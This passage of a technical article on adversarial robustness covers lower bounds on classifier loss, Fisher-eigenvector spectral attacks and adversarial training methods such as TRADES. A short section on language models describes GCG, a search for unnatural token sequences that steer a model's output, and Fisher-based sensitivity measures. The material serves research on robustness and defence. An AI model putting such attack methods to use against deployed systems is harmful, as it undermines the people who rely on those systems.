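Every convex programme has a dual, whose variables are the prices of the constraints. Here these prices describe the attacker's strategy. Each edge e has a price z_e and each point has a price z_v for the constraint q_v ≤ 1. At the optimum they satisfy

p_v = q_v × (z_v + the sum of z_e over all edges at v).

The dual variable z_e is the amount of data that the attacker moves to the place where the two points of edge e meet, and a fraction q_v of it comes from point v. The dual variable z_v is the amount of data from v that the attacker doesn't mix with the other class.

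In the example, each edge has a Lagrange multiplier of 3/8. The attacker moves both B points toward 0, say to −0.75 and 0.75, and sends the point at 0 to either place with equal probability. At each place, two thirds of the data come from class B, which is the probability that the ideal classifier assigns to it. Three quarters of all data now have an uncertain label, with h(1/3) = 0.918 bits each, so H(U|Y) is 0.689 bits. The classifier's loss is also 0.689 bits, which proves that the attack and the classifier are both optimal.

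### The OptProb algorithm

General-purpose solvers are slow on graphs with thousands of points, so Bhagoji and colleagues designed OptProb, an algorithm for two classes. It first guesses that all points of a class have the same q, equal to that class's share of the data. To test the guess, it looks for a set of points, no two of which conflict, that contains a fraction α of class A and a fraction β of class B, with α + β > 1.

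If such a set exists, the guess isn't optimal. The A points in the set conflict only with B points outside it, so the classifier can raise q for these A points by lowering it only for those B points. A small change like this reduces the loss exactly when α + β > 1. The algorithm then splits the graph into two parts, one with the A points inside the set and the B points outside it, and the other with the rest. It repeats the procedure on each part, using the class shares within that part, until every guess passes the test.

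In the four-point example, the first guess is 1/2 for every point. The points at −1.5, 1.5 and 10 have no conflicts with each other and contain half of class A and all of class B, so α + β = 1.5. After the split, the point at 10 is alone and gets q = 1. Class A makes up a third of the other part, so the new guesses are 1/3 for the point at 0 and 2/3 for the B points, and these pass the test.

Each search for a conflict-free set is a maximum-flow problem, like finding how much water a network of pipes can carry, and fast standard algorithms can solve it. OptProb took tens of seconds on benchmark datasets and was up to 3,000 times faster than a general convex solver. On CIFAR-10, the general solver took more than 10,000 seconds for any budget above 5.6.

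### Bounding the error rate by pairing images

Two years earlier, *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) had computed the lowest possible error rate on image data. Its bound is the earlier formula ½ (1 − D_ε), where D_ε is the share of each class that has no partner in the other. Optimal transport is the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost, and D_ε is that cost when moving between two images costs 0 if the attacker can make them meet and 1 otherwise. For a finite dataset, a computer finds D_ε by pairing as many conflicting images as possible. In the four-point example, the point at 0 can be paired only once, so half of each class remains unpaired and the lowest error rate is ½ (1 − ½) = ¼.

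*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives related transport formulas and concludes from them that practitioners should train normally on adversarially modified data instead of training adversarially on normal data. But the worst attack may never move data to some places within the attacker's reach, as in the earlier three-point example, so the modified data wouldn't teach a classifier what to answer there.

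### Results for pairs of image classes

In the 2021 paper, Bhagoji and colleagues computed the optimal loss for classes 3 and 7 of several datasets, using 5,000 training images per class. These are the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the optimal loss is zero up to an ℓ2 budget of about 3 on MNIST and 4 on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly, perturbations of this size would change each MNIST pixel by 11% of the full range and each CIFAR-10 colour value by 7%.

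The usual budgets are smaller. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let each colour value change by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. Even if every value changes by the full 8 steps, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of only 1.74. The 2019 paper also found the classes very well separated under budgets that limit the change per pixel.

Trained networks do much worse. In the 2019 experiments, adversarial training stopped converging above ℓ2 budgets of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST (a dataset of small pictures of clothing) and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Bhagoji and colleagues suspected that much of the data lies close to the decision boundary at these budgets. For CIFAR-10, this can be true only of the boundary the network learned. The bound stays at zero up to a budget of 4, so no cat image in the 2021 sample is within a distance of 8 of any horse image. A boundary halfway between the two classes would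 therefore be at least 4 from every image in the sample, well above the budget of 1.5.

At larger budgets, networks came closer to the optimum. On Fashion-MNIST with a budget of 5, an adversarially trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, had a loss of 0.651 bits on its training images (converted from nats), while the bound was 0.579 bits. A larger ResNet-50 had a measured loss of 0.558 bits, which is below the bound. No classifier's true adversarial loss on the same images can be that low, so the attack used for the measurement probably missed some of the worst perturbations.

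On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 1, the training loss fell to zero, so the network matched the bound on the training images. But on new images, its accuracy under attack was only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Bhagoji and colleagues count this as a large gap from the optimum, but the gap reflects how well the network generalises, which a bound computed for the training images doesn't measure.

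### More than two classes

With three or more classes, knowing which pairs of points can meet is not enough to compute the optimal error rate. Suppose three equally likely points, each of its own class, form an equilateral triangle, and the attacker can move each point by at most 1. If the sides are 1.9 long, any two points can meet, but all three can't, because the centre is 1.10 from each corner. The best classifier gives probability ½ to each of the two possible classes wherever two points can meet, and its error rate is 50%. If the sides are 1.7 long, the centre is 0.98 from each corner, so all three points can meet there and the error rate rises to 66.7%.

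*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a conflict hypergraph, in which one edge can join several points. The q values of all points on an edge can add up to at most 1, and maximising Σ p_v q_v gives the lowest error rate. A classifier may need to randomise to reach that rate. In the larger triangle, a classifier that does not randomise can get only one of the three points right under attack, so its error rate is 66.7% instead of 50%. With two classes, such classifiers can always reach the lowest error rate.

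A ten-class dataset has too many possible edges for an exact solution, so Dai and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds on it. For the lower bound, they keep only edges with at most two, three or four points. This is the same as giving the classifier a shortlist of that many classes, one of which is correct. For the upper bound, they consider putting the images in random order and keeping each image that comes before all the images it conflicts with. The kept images don't conflict with each other, so some classifier gets all of them right. A generalisation of the Caro–Wei theorem from graph theory gives their expected share of the data.

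On the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets, the two bounds almost coincided at small budgets. The upper bound rose sharply once the budget reached about 3.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10. Conflicts among more than two images made surprisingly little difference. At a budget of 3, CIFAR-10 has 3 million conflicting triples and 10 million conflicting groups of four, but including them didn't change the lower bound. A triple matters only when the classifier has some chance of classifying each of the three points correctly. If it always gets one point right and the other two wrong, the pair constraints already ensure that the three q values add up to at most 1.

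The gap between trained networks and the optimum was larger with three classes than with two. Dai and colleagues trained a network to recognise planes, birds and ships using TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's own predictions. At a budget where the optimal error rate was close to zero, the network's error rate on its training images was little below 60%, compared with 66.7% for random guessing. Larger networks helped only slightly at small budgets and not at all at larger ones.

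They also examined certified models, for which a proof guarantees that no attack within the budget can push the error rate above a stated value. For ten-class MNIST, the best guarantees were 27% at a budget of 1.52 and 44% at 2.0. For CIFAR-10, they were 60% at 1.0 and 80% at 2.0. The lower bound was zero in all four cases. Part of this gap may come from weak proofs, since a model's true error rate can be lower than its guarantee.

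### Cross-entropy for many classes

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the cross-entropy bound to any number of classes. For a fixed per-input budget, it minimises the two-class objective, −Σ p_v log q_v, under the same hypergraph constraints as before. An error-rate bound also gives a bound on cross-entropy, because −ln q is never less than 1 − q, but it is weaker. In the four-point example, it gives 0.25 nats (0.361 bits) instead of 0.477 nats (0.689 bits).

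Their theory also covers attackers who pay for each movement instead of obeying a fixed limit. From the attacker's side, the optimal loss in nats is

1 − min [ total mass of λ + Σ KL(μᵤ ‖ λ) + cost of the attack ],

where μᵤ is the attacked data of class u, weighted by how common the class is. The attacker chooses both μᵤ and λ, a distribution over places whose total mass need not be 1. For any given attack, the best λ is the sum of all the μᵤ, which is the distribution of Y. Substituting this gives

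max [ H(U|Y) − cost of the attack ].

This is the information-minimising attack with a price on perturbations in place of a budget.

### Bounds for samples and for populations

The bounds for image datasets are computed as if the training images were the only possible images. The bound for the whole population of possible images may be much higher. On average, the bound for a sample can't exceed the bound for the population, because the best classifier for a sample can be fitted to its particular images. In the 2021 experiments, the bound rose as Bhagoji and colleagues added images, because more images create more conflicts.

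The sample and population bounds can differ greatly in high dimensions. Suppose both classes follow the same Gaussian distribution in 100 dimensions, with variance 1 in each. The data contain no information about the label, so the population bound is a full bit even without an attack. But two random points are typically about 14 apart, and with 5,000 points per class, the closest pair from different classes would be about 9 apart. The sample bound would therefore be zero for budgets up to roughly 4.5. Bhagoji and colleagues compared the two kinds of bound for a pair of overlapping Gaussian classes and found a small gap in 2 dimensions and a much larger one in 100. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, though natural images vary much less freely than independent Gaussian noise.

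Small shifts in the data can also change the optimum abruptly. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives an example with three classes, where the attacker can confuse two but the third is just out of reach. The lowest error rate is 1/3 while any gap to the third class remains, and it jumps to 2/3 once the gap closes and the attacker can confuse all three. A sample in which one class appears slightly too far away can therefore give a bound that is much too low, even if it matches the population closely in other respects.

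### Whether the data or the models are fragile

Yi and colleagues treat fragility as a property of the decision problem, but they demonstrate it only for Gaussian signals and single bits. In general, the data and the model can each account for part of the damage, as an example based on the 2019 paper's Gaussian theory shows. Suppose 100 measurements each have noise of variance 1. The first has mean +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the other 99 have means +0.1 and −0.1. An attacker who can shift each measurement by up to 0.1 can make the 99 weak measurements useless and reduce the strong one's means from ±1 to ±0.9.

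| Classifier | Error rate on clean data | Error rate under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best for clean data (uses all measurements) | 7.9% | 26.2% |
| Best under attack (uses only the first) | 15.9% | 18.4% |

The attack raises the first classifier's error rate by 18.3 percentage points. Of these, 10.5 are unavoidable, because no classifier can get its error rate below 18.4% under attack. The other 7.8 come from relying on the weak measurements. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that such measurements are useful on clean data but become a weakness under attack because the attacker's budget measures distance differently from the noise.

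According to the computed bounds, none of the damage at the attack budgets usually used for images comes from the data. These bounds apply only to the sample, so the optimal loss for the population could still be high. A classifier that stays accurate on new images under attack would rule this out, because its error rate is an upper limit on the optimal one. The certified models give such limits, but for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 1 the limit is about 60%, so the optimal error rate could be anywhere from 0 to about 60%.

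Human vision provides a tighter, though informal, limit. If no perturbation within the budget changes what a person sees in a photograph, that person's error rate under attack is the same as on clean images. Nobody can test every perturbation, but people can usually recognise an object easily after a change of 8 steps in 255. This suggests that most of the loss at such budgets comes from the models and how they learn. At ℓ2 budgets well above 3 on MNIST, the training images conflict, and no classifier can avoid all of the loss.

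The models also failed for more than one reason. The network for planes, birds and ships couldn't fit even its training images, which suggests a problem with its architecture or the training method. The network for cats and horses fitted its training images perfectly at a budget of 1 but failed on new ones, so it may have had too few examples. For Gaussian data, Bhagoji and colleagues calculated in 2019 the lowest loss that any learning method can reach from a given number of examples. Earlier work by Schmidt and colleagues considered data with little noise and attacks that can change each measurement only by a limited amount. They showed that if this limit stays in proportion to the typical difference between the classes in each measurement, the number of examples needed grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of dimensions. No learning method can then find a robust classifier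 from a small dataset, even though one exists.

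## Approximating the attack on a trained neural network

The exact information-minimising attack can't be computed for photographs, because nobody knows their distribution and there are too many possible images to list. The conflict graph gives an attack only on the images in a dataset and can't be used to perturb new ones.

A more practical attack replaces the information in the data with the output of one trained model, which the attacker can compute. The attacker needs only the model and the image to look for the small perturbation that changes this output the most.

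### A different target

Let q(u|x) be the probability that the model gives to label u for input x. The attack solves

max over ‖e‖ ≤ ε of KL(q(U|x) ‖ q(U|x + e)),

where ‖e‖ is the ℓ2 length of the perturbation. The true label doesn't appear in this formula, and a large change in the output need not mean any loss of information about the label. Inverting every report of the coin sensor, for example, changes the classifier's output a great deal but removes no information.

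The cross-entropy identity shows what the attack does maximise. Suppose an attacker doesn't know the label but trusts the model's prediction on the clean image. The loss he expects at x + e is then

−Σ q(u|x) log₂ q(u|x + e) = H(q(U|x)) + KL(q(U|x) ‖ q(U|x + e)).

The entropy term doesn't depend on e, so the data-only attacker maximises the KL divergence. This is a loss-maximising attack that uses the model's prediction in place of the label. If the model misclassifies the clean image, the perturbation may correct the mistake.

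### The input Fisher matrix

For small perturbations, the KL divergence is approximately quadratic in the perturbation. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the proof. The proof uses natural logarithms, so the divergence is in nats (1 nat is 1.443 bits).

Let g_u be the gradient of ln q(u|x) with respect to x. It contains one number for each pixel value, the rate at which the log-probability of label u changes with that value. To second order,

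ln q(u|x + e) ≈ ln q(u|x) + g_u′e + ½ e′H_u e,

where H_u is the matrix of second derivatives and a prime turns a column of numbers into a row. The KL divergence is the average fall in log-probability, weighted by q(u|x). The gradients average to zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and one can rise only if others fall. H_u is the second derivative of q(u|x) divided by q(u|x), minus g_u g_u′. The first part also cancels in the average, which leaves

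KL(q(U|x) ‖ q(U|x + e)) ≈ ½ e′F(x)e, with F(x) = Σ q(u|x) g_u g_u′.

F(x) is the input Fisher matrix. Fisher information usually describes how a distribution responds to changes in a model's parameters, but here the parameters are fixed and the input changes (Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel, 2022, *Canonical foliations of neural networks*).

The best perturbation of length ε points along the eigenvector of F with the largest eigenvalue, λ_max. An eigenvector is a direction that F stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue λ is the stretch factor. A perturbation e of length ε along an eigenvector gives e′Fe = λε². Any other perturbation of this length is a combination of perpendicular eigenvectors and gives ε² times a weighted average of their eigenvalues, so e′Fe cannot exceed λ_max ε². The best perturbation therefore changes the output by about ½λ_max ε² nats.

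With K classes, F has at most K − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, because it is built from K gradients whose weighted average is zero. For CIFAR-10, this means at least 3,063 of the 3,072 perpendicular directions have no effect on the output at this order of approximation.

### A worked example with two classes

A logistic model gives the first of two classes the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w′x + b)), where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Its input Fisher matrix is p(1 − p)ww′, so

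KL ≈ ½ p(1 − p) ‖w‖² ε²,

a formula that Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) give in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*. Suppose the weights have length 4, the model is 90% confident in the first class, and the perturbation has length 0.1. The formula then gives ½ × 0.09 × 16 × 0.01 = 0.0072 nats.

| Perturbation of length 0.1 | Confidence afterwards | KL divergence (nats) | KL divergence (bits) |
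|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, either direction | – | 0.0072 | 0.0104 |
| Towards the decision boundary | 85.8% | 0.0080 | 0.0116 |
| Away from the decision boundary | 93.1% | 0.0065 | 0.0093 |

If v is an eigenvector, so is −v, and the quadratic formula gives both the same value. The true values differ because p(1 − p) grows as p approaches 50%, so the output changes faster near the boundary. The next term in the expansion adds or subtracts 0.0008 nats, which accounts for almost all of the difference. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2019) proves that in a logistic model the best sufficiently small perturbation always moves the input towards the boundary. Choosing the opposite sign makes the model more confident in its answer.

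The attacker therefore has to test both signs. Kim and colleagues keep the sign that gives the larger KL divergence, which requires no label. Tron and colleagues keep the sign that most lowers the probability of the original class.

The approximation also gets worse as the perturbation gets longer. In the example, the boundary is 0.549 from the input. For a perturbation of length 0.5, the formula gives 0.180 nats, while the true values are 0.294 nats towards the boundary and 0.110 nats away from it.

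With two classes, F has only one non-zero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector is w. The ordinary gradient of the loss points along the same line, so calculating the eigenvector gives the attacker no new direction.

### Where the eigenvector and the gradient differ

With three or more classes, the eigenvector and the loss gradient can point in different directions. A neural network usually computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to that class's score. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that F is the covariance matrix of the gradients of these scores, with each class weighted by its probability, so the leading eigenvector is the direction in which the weighted spread of the scores changes the most.

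For example, suppose the input is two numbers. Class A's score is constant, B's rises by 1 for each unit of the first number, and C's rises by 3 for each unit of the second. The model currently predicts A, which is correct.

| Probabilities of A, B and C | Distance to a wrong answer along the loss gradient | Distance along the leading eigenvector |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.845 | 0.604 |
| 50%, 45%, 5% | 0.111 | 0.809 (0.333 with the opposite sign) |

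In the first row, the gradient divides the perturbation equally between B and C. The eigenvector points almost entirely towards C, whose score rises fastest, and reaches a wrong answer with a smaller perturbation. The second row shows that the perturbation that changes the output most can be a poor way to cause an error. B's score is almost as high as A's, so a small perturbation towards B would cause an error, but the eigenvector still points mainly towards C because C's score rises faster. The eigenvector is perpendicular to the loss gradient, so a small perturbation along it mostly shifts probability between the two wrong classes.

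### Computing the eigenvector

For a grey image of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels, F has a million rows and a million columns, as Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) note in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue*. The attacker never has to construct the full matrix.

Let A be the matrix whose K columns are the gradients g_u, each multiplied by the square root of q(u|x). Then F = AA′. The much smaller matrix B = A′A has only K rows and K columns, and its entry for classes u and v is

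√(q(u|x) q(v|x)) × g_u′g_v.

If z is an eigenvector of B with eigenvalue λ, then A′Az = λz. Multiplying both sides by A gives F(Az) = λ(Az), so Az is an eigenvector of F with the same eigenvalue. The attacker finds the leading eigenvector of B and multiplies it by A. For CIFAR-10, this replaces a matrix of 9.4 million entries with one of 100. By the formulas of Wei and colleagues, the number of operations falls from the order of d³ + Kd² to dK² + K³, where d is the number of pixel values. This is a drop from roughly 29 billion operations to roughly 300,000, plus those needed to compute ten gradients.

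Shen and colleagues also switch to a K × K matrix, but theirs leaves out how the network's probabilities depend on the pixels, so its eigenvalues differ from those of F.

Power iteration is an alternative that needs no eigenvalue solver. It starts from a random perturbation e, replaces it with

Fe = Σ q(u|x) (g_u′e) g_u,

rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each multiplication by F enlarges the part of e along the leading eigenvector more than the other parts, so this part gradually takes over.

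Miyato and colleagues avoid computing a separate gradient for each class. The KL divergence has its minimum at e = 0, so its gradient there is zero. At a small perturbation e, the gradient is approximately Fe, and one backward pass through the network computes it. Because the gradient is zero at the clean image, an ordinary gradient attack on the KL divergence has to start from a small random perturbation of that image.

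They found that a single iteration was enough in all their experiments, and called this surprising for two synthetic datasets. Those datasets have only two classes, so F has a single non-zero eigenvalue, and multiplying almost any starting direction by F once gives the exact eigenvector. The eigenvector's sign still depends on the random start, a problem that Kim and colleagues later addressed.

### How confidence hides fragility

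In the logistic example, the factor p(1 − p) is 0.09 at 90% confidence and 0.001 at 99.9%. A confident model therefore has a small input Fisher matrix, but a small change to the input may still cause a misclassification. Multiplying w and b by 10 changes neither the decision boundary nor the predicted class of any input. The same image is still 0.549 from the boundary, but λ_max falls from 1.44 to about 0.0000005, which makes the new model look three million times as robust.

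Zhang and colleagues use the average of λ_max over a dataset as a measure of robustness that doesn't depend on any particular attack. They interpret the small values at high confidence as a sign of a stable and robust region. The rescaled model shows that this can be wrong, at least when comparing different models. They also derive an upper limit on λ_max, which should be

λ_max ≤ 2 × max q(u|x)[1 − q(u|x)] × ‖J‖²,

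where J is the matrix of the scores' gradients and ‖J‖ is its largest singular value. The printed theorem lacks the factor of 2, although the paper's own formula for softmax includes it. Suppose the logistic model has the two scores ½(w′x + b) and −½(w′x + b). The printed limit is then 0.72, but the true value is 1.44.

The matrix describes only the immediate surroundings of the image, which can mislead an attacker. When the model is very confident, its output is almost flat in this region, and the leading eigenvector may point to a class far from the nearest boundary.

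Tron and colleagues therefore use two steps. The first moves along the leading eigenvector at the clean image, using part of the budget. The second moves along the leading eigenvector at the new location, which may point in a different direction. In their experiments on MNIST, this attack fooled the network more often than the single-step attack at every budget they tried. They attribute the improvement to curvature, which a single straight step does not account for.

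### The one-step spectral attack

The single-step attack in that comparison is the one-step spectral attack from *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2018). It moves the image along the leading eigenvector and reverses the perturbation if the loss does not rise. Checking the loss requires the true label, so the attacker is no longer data-only.

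The experiments used power iteration or the Lanczos algorithm, a related method that can find several eigenvectors at once. On CIFAR-10, a full eigenvalue calculation took 1.49 seconds and power iteration took 0.28. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and much larger images, the full calculation was impossible and power iteration took 48 seconds. Randomly sampling classes according to the model's probabilities, with about a fifth as many draws as there are classes, reduced this to about 3 seconds with no observed loss of effectiveness.

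In the main test, the researchers searched for the shortest perturbation that fooled the network on each image. They compared the attack with a single step along the loss gradient. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1.

| Dataset and network | Mean ℓ2 length, gradient | Images fooled, gradient | Mean ℓ2 length, spectral | Images fooled, spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 2.11 | 95.0% | 1.80 | 95.7% |
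| CIFAR-10, shortened VGG-16 | 1.11 | 95.2% | 1.06 | 97.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 0.48 | 100% | 0.47 | 100% |

The spectral attack needed 15% less perturbation on MNIST, but only 5% less on CIFAR-10 and 2% less on ImageNet. Both attacks in the table take a single step, so the results don't show how the spectral attack compares with stronger multi-step methods. Zhao and colleagues also tested a version that recomputes the eigenvector after each small step, and reported that it fooled the networks quickly.

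They prove that their perturbation is "optimal", but by this they mean only that the network doesn't compress it, which means that it contains no part to which the output is insensitive. The loss gradient also meets this condition, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer the eigenvector.

The attack transferred between networks to some extent. With perturbations of length 2 on MNIST, images made to fool LeNet also fooled a VGG network in 54% of cases, and images made to fool the VGG network fooled LeNet in 62%. Images made against ordinary networks fooled adversarially trained ones in 23% of cases on average, while the rate in the opposite direction was 81%. Zhao and colleagues had no firm explanation for this asymmetry.

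They also looked at 800 random images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that λ_max predicts how easy an image is to attack. The shortest successful perturbation fell roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of λ_max rose. The logistic model has the same pattern. When it is confident, the distance to the boundary is approximately

(ln ‖w‖² − ln λ_max) / ‖w‖.

For weights of length 4, each tenfold drop in λ_max adds about 0.58 to the distance. Within one model, confidence alone can therefore produce the correlation. The distance also depends on the weights, so the same λ_max can correspond to a different distance in another model.

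### An earlier use in training

Three years before the spectral attack, Miyato and colleagues used the same KL divergence to improve accuracy on clean data. Their method, virtual adversarial training, finds the perturbation that most changes the model's output and then adjusts the model to reduce this change. It is called "virtual" because the model's own prediction takes the place of the label, so the method can also learn from unlabelled images.

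On MNIST, it reduced the error rate on new clean images from 1.11% to 0.64%, compared with 0.71% for adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget. Random perturbations gave 0.84%, so the choice of direction mattered. The benefit was much larger when few images had labels. With only 100 labelled digits and the rest of the training set unlabelled, the error rate was 2.33%, compared with 21.98% for an ordinary network trained only on the labelled digits.

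Kim and colleagues explain this by the effect on the decision boundary. If the output must stay the same around every image, labelled or not, the boundary has to move to regions with few images. This helps if the classes form separate clusters.

Miyato and colleagues state that their method considers only the model's output given the input, and ignores the distribution of inputs and the joint distribution of inputs and labels. The information-minimising attack depends on both of these distributions. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual for a software library, lists Miyato and colleagues' method among its attacks but notes that it is meant to smooth a model during training, not to cause misclassification.

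### Structured confidence perturbation

In 2026, Wei and colleagues returned to the leading eigenvector to generate examples for adversarial training. They wanted to avoid what they call "pseudo-attacks", perturbations that raise the loss without changing the model's most likely class. They argue that attacks on the cross-entropy loss often produce pseudo-attacks because such attacks lower the probability of the true class but may not change the order of the other classes.

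Maximising the KL divergence can still produce a pseudo-attack. In the logistic example, the perturbation of length 0.1 towards the boundary has the largest KL divergence of any perturbation of that length. It raises the loss from 0.152 to 0.221 bits, but the first class is still the most likely, so the perturbation is a pseudo-attack. In the second row of the three-class table, a perturbation of length 0.2 along the loss gradient changes the model's answer, while one along the eigenvector is a pseudo-attack with either sign.

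Wei and colleagues support their argument with a plot of the model's confidence on attacked CIFAR-10 images. The model was still highly confident on many images from the Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard method, while its confidence fell sharply on images from the new attack. But the plot shows confidence in whichever class the model predicts, so a high-confidence point may be an image that the model now misclassifies, which is a successful attack by their own definition.

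The paper describes two attacks. Single point perturbation adds the KL divergence to the cross-entropy loss and repeatedly takes small steps that increase the sum. The cross-entropy term uses the true label and steers the attack towards misclassification, while the KL term increases with any change in the output. The earlier TRADES training method used only the KL divergence for its attack.

Structured confidence perturbation takes a single step. It computes the K gradients, forms the small matrix B, finds its leading eigenvector z and converts it into the leading eigenvector Az of F. It then changes the image to

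x + ε sign(Az),

where the sign function replaces each entry with +1 or −1 (or 0 if the entry is zero). Every pixel value with a non-zero entry therefore moves by the full ε, which is 8 steps on the scale of 255 in the experiments.

The leading eigenvector is the best direction under a limit on ℓ2 length, but taking the sign of each entry gives a different direction. According to the quadratic formula, the signed vector in the first row of the three-class table achieves 73% of the KL divergence that the eigenvector achieves at the same length.

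The signed vector respects a limit on each pixel, but it may not be the best choice under that limit either. Suppose the leading eigenvector involves a single pixel and has an eigenvalue of 1, while a second is spread evenly over 100 other pixels and has an eigenvalue of 0.9. If each pixel can change by ε, a perturbation along the second eigenvector can be ten times as long as one along the first, so it changes the output 90 times as much. With two classes, the signed vector is optimal for the quadratic formula because F has only one relevant direction.

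The algorithm, as printed, also does not specify whether to use Az or −Az. A numerical solver may return either, so some of the attacks could instead make the model more confident in the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues had already included a check for this. Wei and colleagues nevertheless report that training on these examples improved robustness, which the next section examines.

### Language models

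Research on language models has since used similar measures. These models convert each piece of text, or token, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and then output a probability for every possible next token. The embeddings can be treated as the pixels and the possible next tokens as the classes.

*Breach in the Shield* (2025) uses Fisher information to define a measure of how sensitive a language model is to changes in its inputs or parameters. Because each token the model generates depends on the tokens before it, the paper defines the measure separately for each new token and averages over the random choices of the earlier ones. *GIF* (2026) uses the Fisher information of the next-token distribution with respect to the embeddings of part of a prompt. Its purpose is information-flow control, which concerns how information in the input can reach the output.

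*Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (2025) uses the KL divergence to examine the results of a different attack, GCG, which searches for an unnatural sequence of tokens that leads the model to the same continuation as an ordinary text. The paper measures the divergence between the model's outputs for the two inputs. A larger value counts as better here because it shows that the model can distinguish the unnatural sequence from the original, whereas for an image classifier, a large divergence after a small perturbation is a sign of fragility.

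An eigenvector for the embeddings doesn't directly give an attacker a harmful prompt, because a slightly shifted embedding usually matches no token. An attacker who can only type text has to replace whole tokens, and the nearest suitable replacement may be so far from the original embedding that the quadratic formula no longer describes its effect.

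## Training a model against these attacks

Before training a model against attacks, a defender has to decide how large an attack to prepare for. The ideal classifier depends on that size, even when the defender knows the data distribution exactly.

### Choosing the budget

Wang and colleagues calculated how designing a classifier for the wrong attack budget affects its loss, using a randomly chosen distribution with five labels and five data values. The labels have an entropy of about 2.3 bits, which falls to about 0.49 bits given the clean data (converted from 1.6 and 0.34 nats). The attacker can change only the data, and the budget limits the average squared distance between the clean and changed data. For each budget from 0 to 2, they computed the ideal robust classifier and its worst-case loss against attackers with smaller and larger budgets.

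At every attack budget, the classifier designed for that budget had the lowest loss. Classifiers designed for stronger attacks did worse on clean data, and those designed for weaker attacks did worse under strong ones. The classifier designed for a budget of 1.95 ignored its input and assigned each label a probability equal to its overall frequency, so its loss was about 2.3 bits at every attack budget, including zero.

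The coin sensor follows the same pattern. If an informed attacker can flip a share ε of all readings, with ε at most 0.4, the ideal classifier gives probability 0.9 − ε to whatever the sensor reports.

| Confidence in the sensor's report | Designed for budget | Loss without an attack (bits) | Loss at budget 0.1 (bits) | Loss at budget 0.4 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.469 | 0.786 | 1.737 |
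| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.522 | 0.722 | 1.322 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

By the cross-entropy identity, the robust classifier's extra loss on clean data is the KL divergence of its probabilities from the true ones. This extra loss is limited because the attack budget allows leaving the data unchanged, so the classifier's total clean loss can't exceed h*, the greatest uncertainty the attacker can cause.

The loss of clean performance can be avoided in some cases, although Wang and colleagues call it fundamentally unavoidable. If the attacker can't confuse any of the classes, h* is zero, and the ideal robust classifier also has zero loss on clean data. According to the computed bounds, this is true of the training images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 at the usual budgets.

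Adversarially trained networks still lose accuracy on clean images. Wei and colleagues adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, and most of them classified between 75% and 83% of clean test images correctly. A small ordinary network in Shen and colleagues' experiments reached 90.5%. The ideal trade-off can explain this gap only if the classes overlap much more among all possible images than among the training images. Otherwise the gap comes from the networks and how they learn.

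### What each method changes

Once the budget is set, adversarial training is the most direct method. The alternatives differ in what they change and how much computation they add.

| Method | What it changes in training | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Trains on images perturbed to raise the loss | One gradient per attack step |
| TRADES | Adds a penalty on the largest change in the output | One gradient per attack step |
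| Fisher penalty | Adds a penalty meant to limit the leading eigenvalue | Almost none |
| Optimal soft labels | Replaces certain labels with the ideal classifier's probabilities | Adversarial training, plus a comparison of all pairs of images |
| Worst-case information | Rewards internal features that stay informative under attack | An attack and a second network that estimates information |
| Information bottleneck | Penalises information that the features keep about the input | Usually added noise or a second network |
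| Structured confidence perturbation | Trains on images moved along the leading Fisher eigenvector | One gradient per class |

### TRADES and the KL penalty

Hongyang Zhang, Yaodong Yu and colleagues introduced TRADES in 2019. It separates accuracy from stability:

min over θ of 𝔼[ −log₂ q(U|X) + λ max over e in S of KL(q(·|X) ‖ q(·|X + e)) ],

where q is the model with parameters θ. The first term is the ordinary loss on clean data. The second is the largest change in output that an attacker can cause, and λ sets its weight. The objective has the same form as virtual adversarial training, which Miyato and colleagues had developed mainly for accuracy on clean data.

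If the model gives the correct label a probability of 100% on the clean image, the KL term equals the cross-entropy loss on the attacked image. With λ = 1, TRADES then minimises the sum of the clean and attacked losses, much like adversarial training on a mixture of clean and attacked images. The two methods differ when the model gives the correct label a probability well below 100% on the clean image, such as 30%. Adversarial training still pushes the prediction on the attacked image towards the correct label, whereas the KL term only pushes the clean and attacked predictions towards each other.

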